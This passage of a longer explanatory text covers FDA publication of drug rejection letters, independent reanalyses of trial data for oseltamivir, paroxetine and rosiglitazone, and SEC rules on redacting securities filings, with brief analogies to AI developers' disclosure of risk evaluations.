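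The group pointed out that the FDA took only 108 days to review the vaccine application. The comparison is not quite fair, because a scientist can assess a trial without deciding which words on each page are confidential. But the FDA's proposal would have kept most of the file from people deciding whether to take the vaccine, even though the agency did not claim that most of it was confidential. However, releasing a very large file faster leaves staff less time for other people's requests.

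### What companies left out when the FDA rejected their drugs

Outsiders can learn the FDA's concerns much more directly from a complete response letter, which the agency sends when it declines to approve a drug, than from a trial report. But until 2025, the FDA generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so the company could decide whether to announce the rejection and how to describe it.

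Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared the agency's complete response letters with companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (The BMJ, 2015). They studied all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided each letter into separate statements of a problem, sorted these into seven subject areas and looked for matching statements in the press release.

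| What the FDA's letters contained | Number in the letters | Number matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements of a problem | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

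Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 they issued one that matched nothing in the letter. An investor who relied on press releases would therefore have learned none of the FDA's reasons in about two-fifths of cases. The FDA wanted a new trial in 32 cases, and companies did not mention this in 13 of them. The omission is hard to excuse as a minor detail, because a new trial can take years and matters a great deal for judging the drug's prospects.

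The 14 per cent figure gives a request to change a sentence on the label the same weight as a warning about deaths, so a company could leave out dozens of minor points and still give a fair summary. The study also measured what companies omitted, not whether their statements were false. The FDA therefore overstated the findings when it cited the study in 2025 to support the claim that companies "often misrepresent" its decisions. The row on deaths is stronger evidence of harm, even though it covers only seven letters.

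*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) described the study as part of an FDA campaign to release letters for unapproved drugs. FDA staff had an interest in the result, but they based their counts on the full letters, which outsiders could not read. The later study of refuse-to-file letters found even less disclosure. Companies revealed receiving only 16 of 103 letters and disclosed about 5 per cent of the FDA's reasons. If an AI developer summarised an outside evaluator's criticisms instead of publishing them, readers would likewise be unable to check what had been left out.

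### The letters go online

An FDA task force had recommended publication in 2010, but companies objected and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported the idea at his confirmation hearing but then decided against it. In Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes Gottlieb as saying that the obstacle was the staff time needed for redaction, not industry opposition.

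On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented this as a way to help companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes. But the letters all concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most were already available in the review files. The collection made them easier to find and compare but added little new information.

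The next release, in September, was a much larger change. The FDA posted 89 previously unpublished letters for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly after sending them. Agency staff would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but leave the companies' names visible.

FDA staff decided what to redact from the complete response letters and when to publish them, without the company's involvement. When someone requests a document under FOIA, by contrast, the FDA's regulations require it to warn the company before releasing potentially confidential information, and the company can object or ask a court to intervene.

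### Whether company announcements became fuller

Companies now had a reason to be more careful about what they said. The law firm Debevoise warned in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors could compare a company's statements with the FDA's letter and cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit. If a company claimed not to understand why the FDA had rejected its drug, investors could check that claim against the reasons given in the published letter.

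Analysts think announcements did improve. Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen said in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies seemed to be giving more detail about rejections. She recalled an earlier case in which a company kept saying it needed clarity from the FDA. When she obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, she found that the FDA's position had been clear throughout. In February 2026, by contrast, Disc Medicine published the FDA's letter rejecting its drug bitopertin alongside its own announcement.

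This evidence is encouraging but limited. Baral was giving a personal impression and knew of no formal count. Disc may not be typical, because its chief executive praised the new policy. Researchers could now use the published letters to repeat the 2015 comparison without privileged access to the FDA, though they would miss anything the agency had redacted. They would also need to compare similar kinds of rejection, because a company may find it easier to be frank about a factory fault than about deaths in a trial.

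Publication may also change the letters. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies would write their applications differently and the FDA would write its letters differently once both knew the public would read them. Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency* notes that the agency revised a letter to the drug company Corcept to make it clearer without changing the facts, and suggests that it may have been writing for a new audience. Clearer letters would help outsiders, but reviewers might leave difficult points for private meetings, whose minutes remain confidential.

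### The case against publication

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request for the FDA to change its policy, on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm asked the agency to warn companies before publishing a letter and to give them ten days to object. The firm also argued that the existing practice was unlawful and should stop immediately.

*CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) summarizes the petition's arguments. The most concrete concerned FDA regulations that keep even the existence of an application confidential until the company discloses it. According to the petition, at least 36 of the 127 letters for unapproved drugs in the FDA's database revealed applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged. Another argument was that the FDA had changed a long-standing policy without explaining the change or considering companies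 that had relied on the old one.

Lawyers who had worked at the FDA shared some of these doubts. Elizabeth Jungman, a former chief of staff, said in BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* that publishing certain letters was "just not legal", but also that inaccurate press releases drove FDA staff "crazy". Eva Temkin, who had worked in the agency's legal office, complained in BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump* that the FDA had imposed transparency without a transparent process.

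The petition's argument about competition is harder to assess. According to the petition, four letters contained detailed clinical criticisms that the FDA should have redacted, and one, to Immedica Pharma, gave competitors a road map to approval. PTC had argued much the same in Europe. If a company spends years learning that the FDA will not accept a certain trial design, rivals who read the letter can avoid the mistake without spending those years. The FDA regards that as one of the main benefits of publication. Publication may also spare patients from joining a trial that cannot answer the agency's questions, which the petition omits when it describes the drawbacks.

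The petition said the FDA had left substantive deficiencies unredacted in almost half of the letters. But without the deficiencies, outsiders would learn little more from a letter than that the drug had failed. Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* also says that none of the petition's examples of supposedly confidential information makes sense.

Companies have a better argument about fairness. A complete response letter gives the FDA's side of a dispute and may make a drug's prospects look worse than they are, which could deter the investors needed to fund another trial. The company can publish a reply, but a warning before publication would give it time to prepare one and to point out secret information that FDA staff had missed. A ten-day limit would keep the delay fairly short, unless companies regularly went to court.

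### Pauses, a restart and a planned rule

The FDA stopped publishing new letters in April 2026, after the petition arrived, without announcing it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, confirmed the pause to the trade publication Fierce Biotech in July. For more than two months before that, someone checking the database could not have told whether the FDA had stopped rejecting drugs or had just stopped posting the letters.

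The agency posted a new batch of letters on 10 July, a few days after the confirmation. Fierce Biotech counted 14, the oldest dated 23 April, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16. A department spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over and that the FDA had been improving how it reviewed and redacted letters. The spokesperson did not say that companies would receive the warning they had asked for.

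The government also tried to strengthen the policy's legal basis. Before he left office in May, Makary asked Congress to give the FDA explicit authority to release information from the letters. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported in July that officials planned to propose a rule in October. The rule would end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential. Dickos told BioSpace that the request to Congress sounded like an admission of legal weakness, and that the rule might not settle how much of each letter the FDA could publish.

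On 28 October, Morrison still described the policy as unstable. He expected the letters to remain in dispute as Congress considered renewing the law under which drug companies pay fees towards FDA reviews. The renewal is due by the end of September 2027. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again. A company whose drug is rejected under these conditions can't be sure that investors will ever read the FDA's letter, so it has less reason to describe the agency's objections in full.

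## How analysts rechecked drug safety claims from clinical study reports

Anyone who obtains a clinical study report still has to check whether it supports what the company told doctors. Three groups of analysts did this for well-known drugs, with different amounts of evidence. The group studying oseltamivir, an influenza drug, eventually had the full study reports. The group studying paroxetine, an antidepressant, could also read some of the forms that doctors had filled in for individual patients. The group studying rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, relied heavily on summary results that the manufacturer had posted online. All three groups challenged the accepted view of the drug they studied, though two of the challenges met serious counter-arguments.

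### Ten trials behind a stockpile

Before the influenza pandemic of 2009, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu. The US health department said the drug would cut hospital admissions and save lives. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, claims of this kind to one paper that Kaiser and colleagues published in 2003 with Roche's support. The paper was a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of ten trials Roche had run in the late 1990s. It reported that patients on the drug had fewer complications and hospital admissions.

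The FDA knew about the same trials but reached the opposite conclusion, that Roche had not shown that the drug reduced complications. It made Roche say so on the label and cited the company for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. But the FDA did not publicly challenge the US health department, which made stronger claims from the same evidence.

Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence, had repeated the claim about complications in its review of influenza drugs. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out in a comment on the review that this claim relied on the Kaiser paper, and that most of the paper's ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. The reviewers lacked the data to answer him, so they asked Roche for it.

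### Four years of requests

In December 2009 the reviewers set out their doubts in The BMJ. Roche replied that it would release full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days". It then sent about 3,200 pages, but these were only part of the reports. Doshi and two other reviewers later published Roche's reasons for not sending the rest, along with their responses.

| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' answer |
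|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another group was starting a similar meta-analysis. | Roche did not explain why this prevented it from sharing the same data with Cochrane. |
| December 2009 | The reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement. | The agreement would have kept the data secret, and even the existence of the agreement. |
| August 2010 | Some of the reviewers lacked independence. | They asked for specifics, and Roche never answered directly. |
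| January 2011 | The reviewers had all the data they required. | They did not have the trial protocols or the full history of changes to them. |
| April 2011 | Regulators had the job of reviewing detailed information. | Independent researchers also assess benefits and risks, and need the same details. |

This account comes from the reviewers, who were party to the dispute. They did accept as reasonable one of Roche's requests, to see their analysis plan before sending reports of further trials. They published a peer-reviewed plan and sent it to Roche in December 2010, but still did not receive the reports.

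Roche's argument about regulators was also factually weak. In January 2012 the company said it had made full data available to health authorities around the world. But the EMA told the reviewers that it did not hold the full reports of at least 15 oseltamivir trials, apparently because it had never expressly asked for them.

The reviewers also failed to notice at first that the 3,200 pages were incomplete, and Roche later reminded them that they had seemed satisfied. Study reports follow a standard structure, so an analyst can check which sections are missing. The reviewers made a similar check for missing trials by searching for every oseltamivir trial, including those outside the Kaiser paper, and sending Roche a list. Roche replied that the listed trials were already published in journals, already summarized on its website, or unfinished. The exchange did not produce any reports, but it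 helped show how many trials there were.

In 2011 the reviewers obtained tens of thousands of pages from the EMA through an access request. Even these partial reports changed their view of the published evidence. Doshi and colleagues found serious adverse events in trials whose journal articles reported none. They also learned what the placebo capsules contained and how investigators decided whether to record pneumonia as a complication of influenza or as an adverse event. They found no commercially sensitive information in the EMA's documents, although the agency had redacted very little.

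Roche and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes a similar drug called zanamivir, handed over their full reports in 2013. MDedge's *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety* credits a four-year campaign in which the reviewers and The BMJ's editors publicly pressured both companies. The reviewers had no legal power to make either company release anything.

### What the full reports showed

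Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) obtained 107 study reports on the two drugs, totalling more than 160,000 pages, for their finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They first judged whether each trial had a suitable design, then analysed the results of those that had enough usable data, including 20 trials of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants.

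In adults, oseltamivir shortened the time before symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3, a difference of 16.8 hours. It shortened that time by 29 hours in otherwise healthy children, but children with asthma did not benefit. The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions in adults or children. The difference in adults was 0.15 percentage points, with a confidence interval that extended nearly one point in each direction. This interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

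The result for pneumonia shows why the reviewers wanted more than summary tables. Patients on oseltamivir had fewer reported cases, about one fewer per 100 adults treated. But no trial had defined pneumonia, and none of the oseltamivir treatment trials reported cases confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the drug had no significant effect. A journal article could have reported the overall reduction accurately without telling readers how weak the diagnoses were.

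The reviewers also found that the drug caused vomiting in about one in 22 adults treated and nausea in about one in 28. When healthy people took it to prevent influenza, about one additional person in 94 had a psychiatric adverse event. But the drug reduced the share of people who developed symptomatic influenza by about 3 percentage points in the prevention trials, and adults who took it as treatment had less diarrhoea and fewer cardiac events.

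The full reports could not correct flaws in the trials themselves. In half of the oseltamivir trials, the procedures were described too poorly for the reviewers to rule out bias in how investigators assigned patients to treatment. In 11 of them, the placebo looked different from the drug. The review therefore concluded that the trials do not settle whether oseltamivir prevents complications, though some of the review's supporters and critics took it to claim more.

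Roche rejected the findings. In a statement quoted in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, the company called the methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and warned of serious consequences for public health.

### Why a second analysis found fewer admissions

Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) published a stronger reply in The Lancet the next year, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*. They analysed individual data on 4,328 patients from nine trials, some of them unpublished. Roche supplied the data and paid for the work through an unrestricted grant to a foundation. According to the acknowledgements reproduced by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford (CEBM, 2015), neither Roche nor the foundation had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish.

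| Outcome in adults | Cochrane review (2014), all treated patients | Lancet analysis (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter | 25.2 hours shorter in patients with confirmed influenza; 17.8 hours shorter in all patients |
| Hospital admission | No significant difference | 0.6% on the drug and 1.7% on placebo, in patients with confirmed influenza |
| Chest complications | Fewer unverified cases of pneumonia, but no significant effect with a detailed diagnostic form | Complications that needed antibiotics: 4.9% on the drug and 8.7% on placebo, in patients with confirmed influenza |
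| Nausea | 3.66 percentage points more | 3.7 percentage points more |
| Vomiting | 4.56 percentage points more | 4.7 percentage points more |

The two analyses agree closely when they include the same patients. Their estimates of the drug's effect on symptoms in all patients differ by one hour, even though Cochrane measured the time until symptoms first eased and the Lancet team measured the time until all symptoms had eased. They also agree on nausea and vomiting. The larger differences come from which patients and outcomes each analysis included. NEJM Journal Watch drew attention to Cochrane's use of aggregate results instead of data on each patient, but that does not seem to explain most of the disagreement.

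Cochrane used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the group the trial assigned them to. Many of these patients had a fever and a cough but not influenza. The Lancet team reported complications and hospital admissions for patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. An antiviral drug should help only people who have the virus, so counting the others dilutes the measured effect. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that the Lancet analysis found no benefit in patients without confirmed influenza, as one would expect if the drug acts on the virus.

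Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of the patients had influenza. If the drug cut their admissions by 1.1 percentage points and did nothing for the rest, the reduction across all patients would be about 0.7 points. Cochrane's confidence interval includes an effect of that size, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But including uninfected patients would not by itself bring the difference down to 0.15 points. Either uninfected patients on the drug had more admissions than those on placebo, perhaps by chance, or the two teams counted different trials and events.

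The Lancet team's choice also had a problem. One way to confirm influenza is to look for a fourfold rise in the patient's antibodies. Jefferson and colleagues found that the share of patients with such a rise was about 5 percentage points lower on oseltamivir than on placebo. If the drug weakens the antibody response, some infected patients who took it will have tested negative and been excluded from the analysis, while similar patients on placebo stayed in. The two groups would then not be fully comparable. The 5-point difference looks too small to explain the whole difference in admissions, but admissions were rare, so wrongly excluding a few patients could affect the result.

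The choice of outcome also made a difference. The Lancet team counted chest complications that required antibiotics more than 48 hours after a patient joined the trial. Prescriptions are easy to count and matter to patients, but they record a doctor's decision, not necessarily the patient's illness. Cochrane looked separately at pneumonia, bronchitis, and complications that investigators classed as serious or that made patients leave the trial, and found no significant effect on bronchitis or the serious complications.

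Both choices of patients are valid. A doctor who prescribes without a test needs to know what happens to everyone with a flu-like illness, while a doctor with a positive test result needs the figures for infected patients. The results are harder to apply for a government buying the drug for a pandemic, because these trials mostly tested otherwise healthy people during ordinary influenza seasons. The Cochrane reviewers were unsure whether their findings applied to a pandemic.

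*From neuraminidase inhibitors to novel mechanisms*, a 2026 review, describes the effectiveness of this class of drugs as still contested. It cites pooled data on more than 29,000 patients with the 2009 pandemic strain, among whom early treatment was associated with a lower risk of death. These patients were not in randomised trials, so those treated early may have differed from the rest in other ways. A later meta-analysis of several influenza drugs, *Comparison of Antiviral Agents for Seasonal Influenza Outcomes*, included only published trials. This makes the work much more manageable but gives up the main protection that the Cochrane reviewers had spent four years trying to obtain.

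### Study 329 and the missing suicidal events

Between 1994 and 1998, SmithKline Beecham, later part of GSK, tested paroxetine in adolescents with major depression. The trial, Study 329, assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo. In 2001, Keller and colleagues reported in a leading child psychiatry journal that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group, and the article became influential.

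In 2013 a group of researchers invited companies to correct misleading reports of their trials, and said outsiders would do it if the companies did not. GSK did not offer to correct the article on Study 329, saying it reflected its authors' honest views and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues then reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015).

To recheck whether the drug worked, the analysts needed only the study report, the protocol and the data on each patient. The protocol named two main outcomes: the change in a patient's score on a standard depression scale, and the proportion of patients who improved by a set amount. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 4 points the protocol had set as the minimum that would matter clinically. About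 67 per cent of patients on paroxetine and 55 per cent on placebo responded, which was also not a significant difference. A trial of this size could miss a small benefit, but these results did not support the article's claim to have found one.

The company's study report contained the same efficacy figures as the article for the planned outcomes. The article looked better mainly because it also reported four outcomes that were not in the protocol, and only those four had significant results. The company said it had added them to an analysis plan about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. If so, it could not have picked them by their results, but the reanalysis team repeatedly asked GSK for the plan and never received it. The team also found that the article compared each drug with placebo directly, although the protocol allowed this only if a test of all three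 groups together was significant, which it was not.

The reanalysis changed the account of harms more dramatically.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The article and the study report had mostly listed these events as "emotional lability", a term that could also describe a patient who cries easily. Le Noury and colleagues went back to the words the trial doctors had used and classified them with a standard medical dictionary. They also counted events that happened while patients were tapering off the drug. They acknowledged that a few classifications were debatable and that different decisions would change the totals.

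Some of the pattern was visible in the original article. It reported 115 "nervous system" events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. But this category included headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group and accounted for 54 of the events on paroxetine and 50 on placebo. Without them, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, or about four to one. The reanalysis team counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

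The article also left out adverse events that affected fewer than 5 per cent of patients. Such a cutoff keeps a table short, but it can hide a problem that doctors record under different names. If they write agitation for one patient, nervousness for another and anxiety for a third, each label may fall below the limit. The article reported 265 adverse events of all kinds on paroxetine, the study report 338 and the reanalysis 481. The placebo count also rose, from 207 in the article to 330 in the reanalysis, so the larger total alone does not show that the drug was more dangerous than readers had thought, and the kinds of events matter more than their number.

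### A thousand hours for a third of the records

To check whether the study report was complete, the team needed the case report forms, about 77,000 pages on which the trial doctors had recorded each patient's progress. After long negotiations, GSK agreed to show them, but only through a remote computer system that displayed one page at a time. The team could not print, annotate or sort the pages, and effectively only one person could do the work. Examining the forms of 93 patients, roughly a third of the total, took about a thousand hours. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms, with no pattern the team could detect.

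The forms for the 31 paroxetine patients in this group contained 159 adverse events, but the study report's patient-by-patient list included only 136 of them. So even the full, unredacted study report omitted about one in seven of the events doctors recorded. The team had chosen patients who dropped out or were known to have become suicidal, so the rate of missing events may have differed among the other patients.

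Le Noury and colleagues concluded that a study report may be enough to recheck whether a drug works, but that rechecking its harms requires the patient records. The EMA does not yet routinely publish those records under Policy 0070.

Two of the analysts had conflicts of interest. One had testified as an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid the other to analyse documents in a class action about Study 329. To limit the effect of their own views, the team sent their analysis plan to GSK before they began, classified the adverse events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and published their tables and the reasons for their decisions on suicidal events. Readers can therefore dispute individual decisions without having to trust either the company or its critics.

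Such corrections matter beyond the one trial because other researchers include its results in their meta-analyses. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much older trials with serious data problems had affected estimates for the whole group of drugs.

### What summary results could show about rosiglitazone

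A lawsuit over paroxetine led indirectly to the best-known challenge to a diabetes drug. *Sharing Individual Participant Data* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials of paroxetine in children. GSK agreed that year to post details of all its clinical trials online, including those of rosiglitazone (sold as Avandia), which lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes.

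Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic used these postings, published articles and other sources for a 2007 meta-analysis of 42 trials with 27,847 patients. The main result in *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* is an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attack, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and 1 means no difference. If 6 in every 1,000 patients on other treatments had a heart attack, a ratio of 1.43 would mean 8 or 9 in every 1,000 on rosiglitazone. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was higher, at 1.64, but its interval of 0.98 to 2.74 included the possibility of no effect.

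The lower end of the confidence interval for heart attacks was very close to 1, so small changes in method could change whether the increase was statistically significant. Most of the trials were designed to measure blood sugar over fairly short periods, and doctors may not have looked for heart attacks consistently. The statistical method also gave no weight to trials in which nobody had a heart attack. *Rosiglitazone and Myocardial Infarction in Patients Previously Prescribed Metformin* cites research suggesting that this could have exaggerated the risk. With other statistical corrections, the increase was no longer significant.

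However, the re-analysis *Rosiglitazone* notes that meta-analyses by GSK itself, the FDA and Cochrane supported the warning sign Nissen and Wolski had found. According to *Thiazolidinediones*, another group pooled four trials with 14,291 patients and found a 42 per cent higher risk of heart attack and about twice the risk of heart failure, but no increase in cardiovascular deaths. These analyses used many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

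Summary results could not resolve the dispute because they gave the number of heart attacks in each group, but not when each one happened, how long the patient had taken the drug or whether the diagnosis was sound. An analyst with the patients' records could have checked all three.

Regulators changed course more than once. In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk to the heart. In 2009 RECORD, a long trial that GSK had begun at the request of European regulators, reported more heart failure but no overall increase in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* describes the trial's evidence on heart attacks as inconclusive. In 2010 the EMA suspended the drug and the FDA severely restricted it.

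The FDA then asked for an independent check of RECORD. Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed its data and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In 2013 the FDA moved to lift its main restrictions on rosiglitazone. By then most doctors had turned to other drugs, and the European suspension stayed in place.

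Even so, Nissen and Wolski had found a possible danger in results that were already public, and it was serious enough to justify seeking better evidence. Trial summaries gave regulators a reason to investigate but a much weaker basis for a final decision. Before RECORD was reassessed, Doshi and colleagues credited the public results with uncovering harm, a claim that now looks more certain than the evidence allows.

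### Four steps for rechecking a claim

The three groups did not follow a common manual, but their work had four steps in common:

1. List every study that should exist.
2. Compare the fullest available report with the published claim.
3. Count the harms again from the lowest level of data available.
4. Publish the method.

Analysts should start by listing the drug's trials, because even a careful analysis can mislead if it covers only the studies that a company chose to publish. They can build the list from trial registries, regulators' files, journal articles and the company's own statements. It should include unfinished trials and mark each report as complete, partial or missing. GSK's legal settlement made this step much easier for rosiglitazone. The oseltamivir reviewers had to build their list largely by themselves, and they used it to decide which reports to request.

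The protocol is usually the most useful document for the comparison. The analyst checks whether the published article uses the same main outcomes, patients and statistical tests as the protocol, and looks for a dated explanation of any change. Staff at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, measured how much articles leave out by checking items about each trial's methods and outcomes. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of these items, compared with 46 per cent for journal articles and 51 per cent for entries in trial registries.

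When counting harms, analysts should start from the doctors' original descriptions if they can, and classify each harm before seeing which treatment the patient received. They should include rare events, keep severe events separate from mild ones and avoid categories so broad that common complaints hide dangerous ones. They also need to state what kind of source each number comes from. Counts copied accurately from patients' records and from a company's summary table can still differ, as they did in Study 329.

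Publishing the method helps readers judge the analysts' claims as well as the company's. Companies worry that hostile researchers will search a large body of data until they find something alarming. Doshi and colleagues suggested that researchers register their plans in advance, so that others can tell a planned result from one found by searching. Publication also helps when honest analysts disagree. Both oseltamivir teams stated which patients and outcomes they counted, so readers can see that the argument over hospital admissions is largely about those choices, and can decide which question they need answered.

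Few outsiders can spend four years asking for documents or a thousand hours reading them through a remote viewer, so most company claims never receive this kind of check. In 2012 Doshi and his co-authors knew of only three other independent groups that had based a review mainly on study reports or other regulatory documents. Analysts with less time can start with a single claim that people rely on for an important decision, find the outcome or count that supports it, and trace that figure as far back as they can in the documents.

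## How companies redact securities filings, and what a redaction tells investors

Investors who find a redacted clause in a contract can seldom get the kind of access that the oseltamivir reviewers eventually won. They have to guess what the missing words say and decide whether to pay less for the company's shares as a result. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and securities filings give them thousands of redactions to test their theories on. Readers of a redacted AI risk report also have to judge a company without seeing what it removed.

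### Applying to the SEC

A listed company that signs a material contract has four days to announce it and must file the text then or with its next regular report, according to *Redacted* (2023), the SMU Cox business school's account of research by one of its professors. Until 2019, a company that wanted to keep part of the text secret had to apply to the SEC. It applied under Rule 406 for documents filed under the Securities Act of 1933, such as the registration statement for a sale of shares, and under Rule 24b-2 for those filed under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, such as annual reports. Companies can still use both rules, though few do.

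The company files the contract on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, with a mark at each gap. It also sends the SEC an application and a complete copy on paper, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) tells it to put in a separate envelope marked "Confidential Treatment". Under the SEC staff's guidance, the company must:

- name the exemption in the Freedom of Information Act that covers the text, and explain why it applies
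- justify the length of time for which it wants secrecy
- explain in detail, from its own circumstances, why investors do not need the information
- agree that the SEC may pass the text to other agencies and to Congress.

If staff think a redacted term may be material, they call the company to discuss it and may then ask for an amended application and a fuller exhibit. They also ask for narrower redactions if the company has removed more than it normally keeps private. Once satisfied, they issue an order and post it with the company's filings. These orders typically last no longer than ten years, according to *Guide to Maintaining the Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information in Agreements Filed* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2024).

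SEC staff almost never refused applications outright. The SEC received 1,239 applications in its 2018 fiscal year and granted 1,188. *Silent Treatment* (Wilhelm and Byrne, 2023) reports that the SEC formally denied only one application from 2014 to 2018. Companies withdrew 1 per cent of applications after staff decided the information was too important to redact, and staff granted 11 per cent only after making the company cut back or change its redactions.

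Comparing the SEC with the EMA's first-year refusal rate of 76 per cent overstates the SEC's leniency, because the EMA counts single passages, whereas one SEC application can cover many passages and several contracts. SEC staff also negotiated before they decided, but still left roughly seven applications in eight as the company had written them.

### Redacting without permission

In the 2015 FAST Act, Congress told the SEC to simplify its disclosure rules. The SEC responded in March 2019 by letting companies redact material contracts without first applying for permission. A company must note the redaction in its list of exhibits and prominently on the first page of the contract, and put brackets wherever it has removed text.

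The rule originally let companies redact information that was not material and would probably cause competitive harm if published. In November 2020, after *Argus Leader* had loosened the meaning of "confidential", the SEC replaced the harm condition with a requirement that the information be of a kind the company "customarily and actually" treats as private or confidential. The information must still be immaterial.

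| | Application under Rule 406 or 24b-2 | Redaction under the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | SEC staff | The company |
| Full text and reasons | The company sends both with its application | The company sends them only if staff ask |
| Time limit | The order sets an expiry date | None |
| SEC's copy of the full text | Staff keep it | Staff return or destroy it if the company asks |

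The SEC argued that applications took companies a lot of time and money, and that any harm to investors from dropping them would be minimal. In comments on the proposal, the Council of Institutional Investors and Public Citizen warned that companies might redact much more than staff would have allowed. The SEC replied that staff could still examine any redaction they chose.

SEC Commissioner Robert Jackson voted against the change. In *Statement on Final Rules Implementing FAST Act* (2019), he cited research suggesting that redactions already hid information that insiders or the market considered important. He expected companies to redact more freely and investors to demand compensation for the extra uncertainty. He went too far in writing that SEC staff "cannot intervene", since they can still demand the full text and an amended filing. The majority said it had changed only the procedure,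 not the principles governing what a company may redact. But Jackson had a good point about incentives, because a company has less reason to apply those principles strictly if it doubts that anyone will check.

### What counts as material

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would affect the total mix of information available to investors. Whether a contract term is material therefore depends on the company as well as the contract. If a manufacturer gives one of its 300 customers a 20 per cent discount, its investors probably don't need to know. If the manufacturer has only one customer, the same discount might determine whether it makes a profit.

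Baltz (2019) explains in *New Rules for Omitting Competitively Sensitive Information in SEC-Filed Material Contracts* that a company may redact information from a contract it files only if the information is both immaterial and sensitive for the company itself. It may not leave out a material term, even one it has carefully kept secret, and a promise of secrecy to the other party is not a sufficient reason to redact.

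Critics of the original rule considered its two conditions incompatible, because investors would probably want to know anything that competitors could use to do serious damage. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) calls the conditions "inherently contradictory". That is too strong, because a rival might learn a lot from a list of ingredients that tells investors almost nothing about profits. But in the examples the paper examines, companies had often redacted information about business performance, such as the prices and quantities in a contract to supply aloe vera gel. The 2020 wording removed the tension from the text of the rule, but companies still mostly keep information private because it is valuable.

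### How staff challenge a redaction

SEC staff review only some filings. When they choose a redacted contract, the company usually learns of it from a letter requesting a paper copy of the full contract with the redacted words highlighted. Breheny and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, advise companies to send the copy without defending their redactions at this stage, and to ask the SEC to keep it confidential and return or destroy it afterwards.

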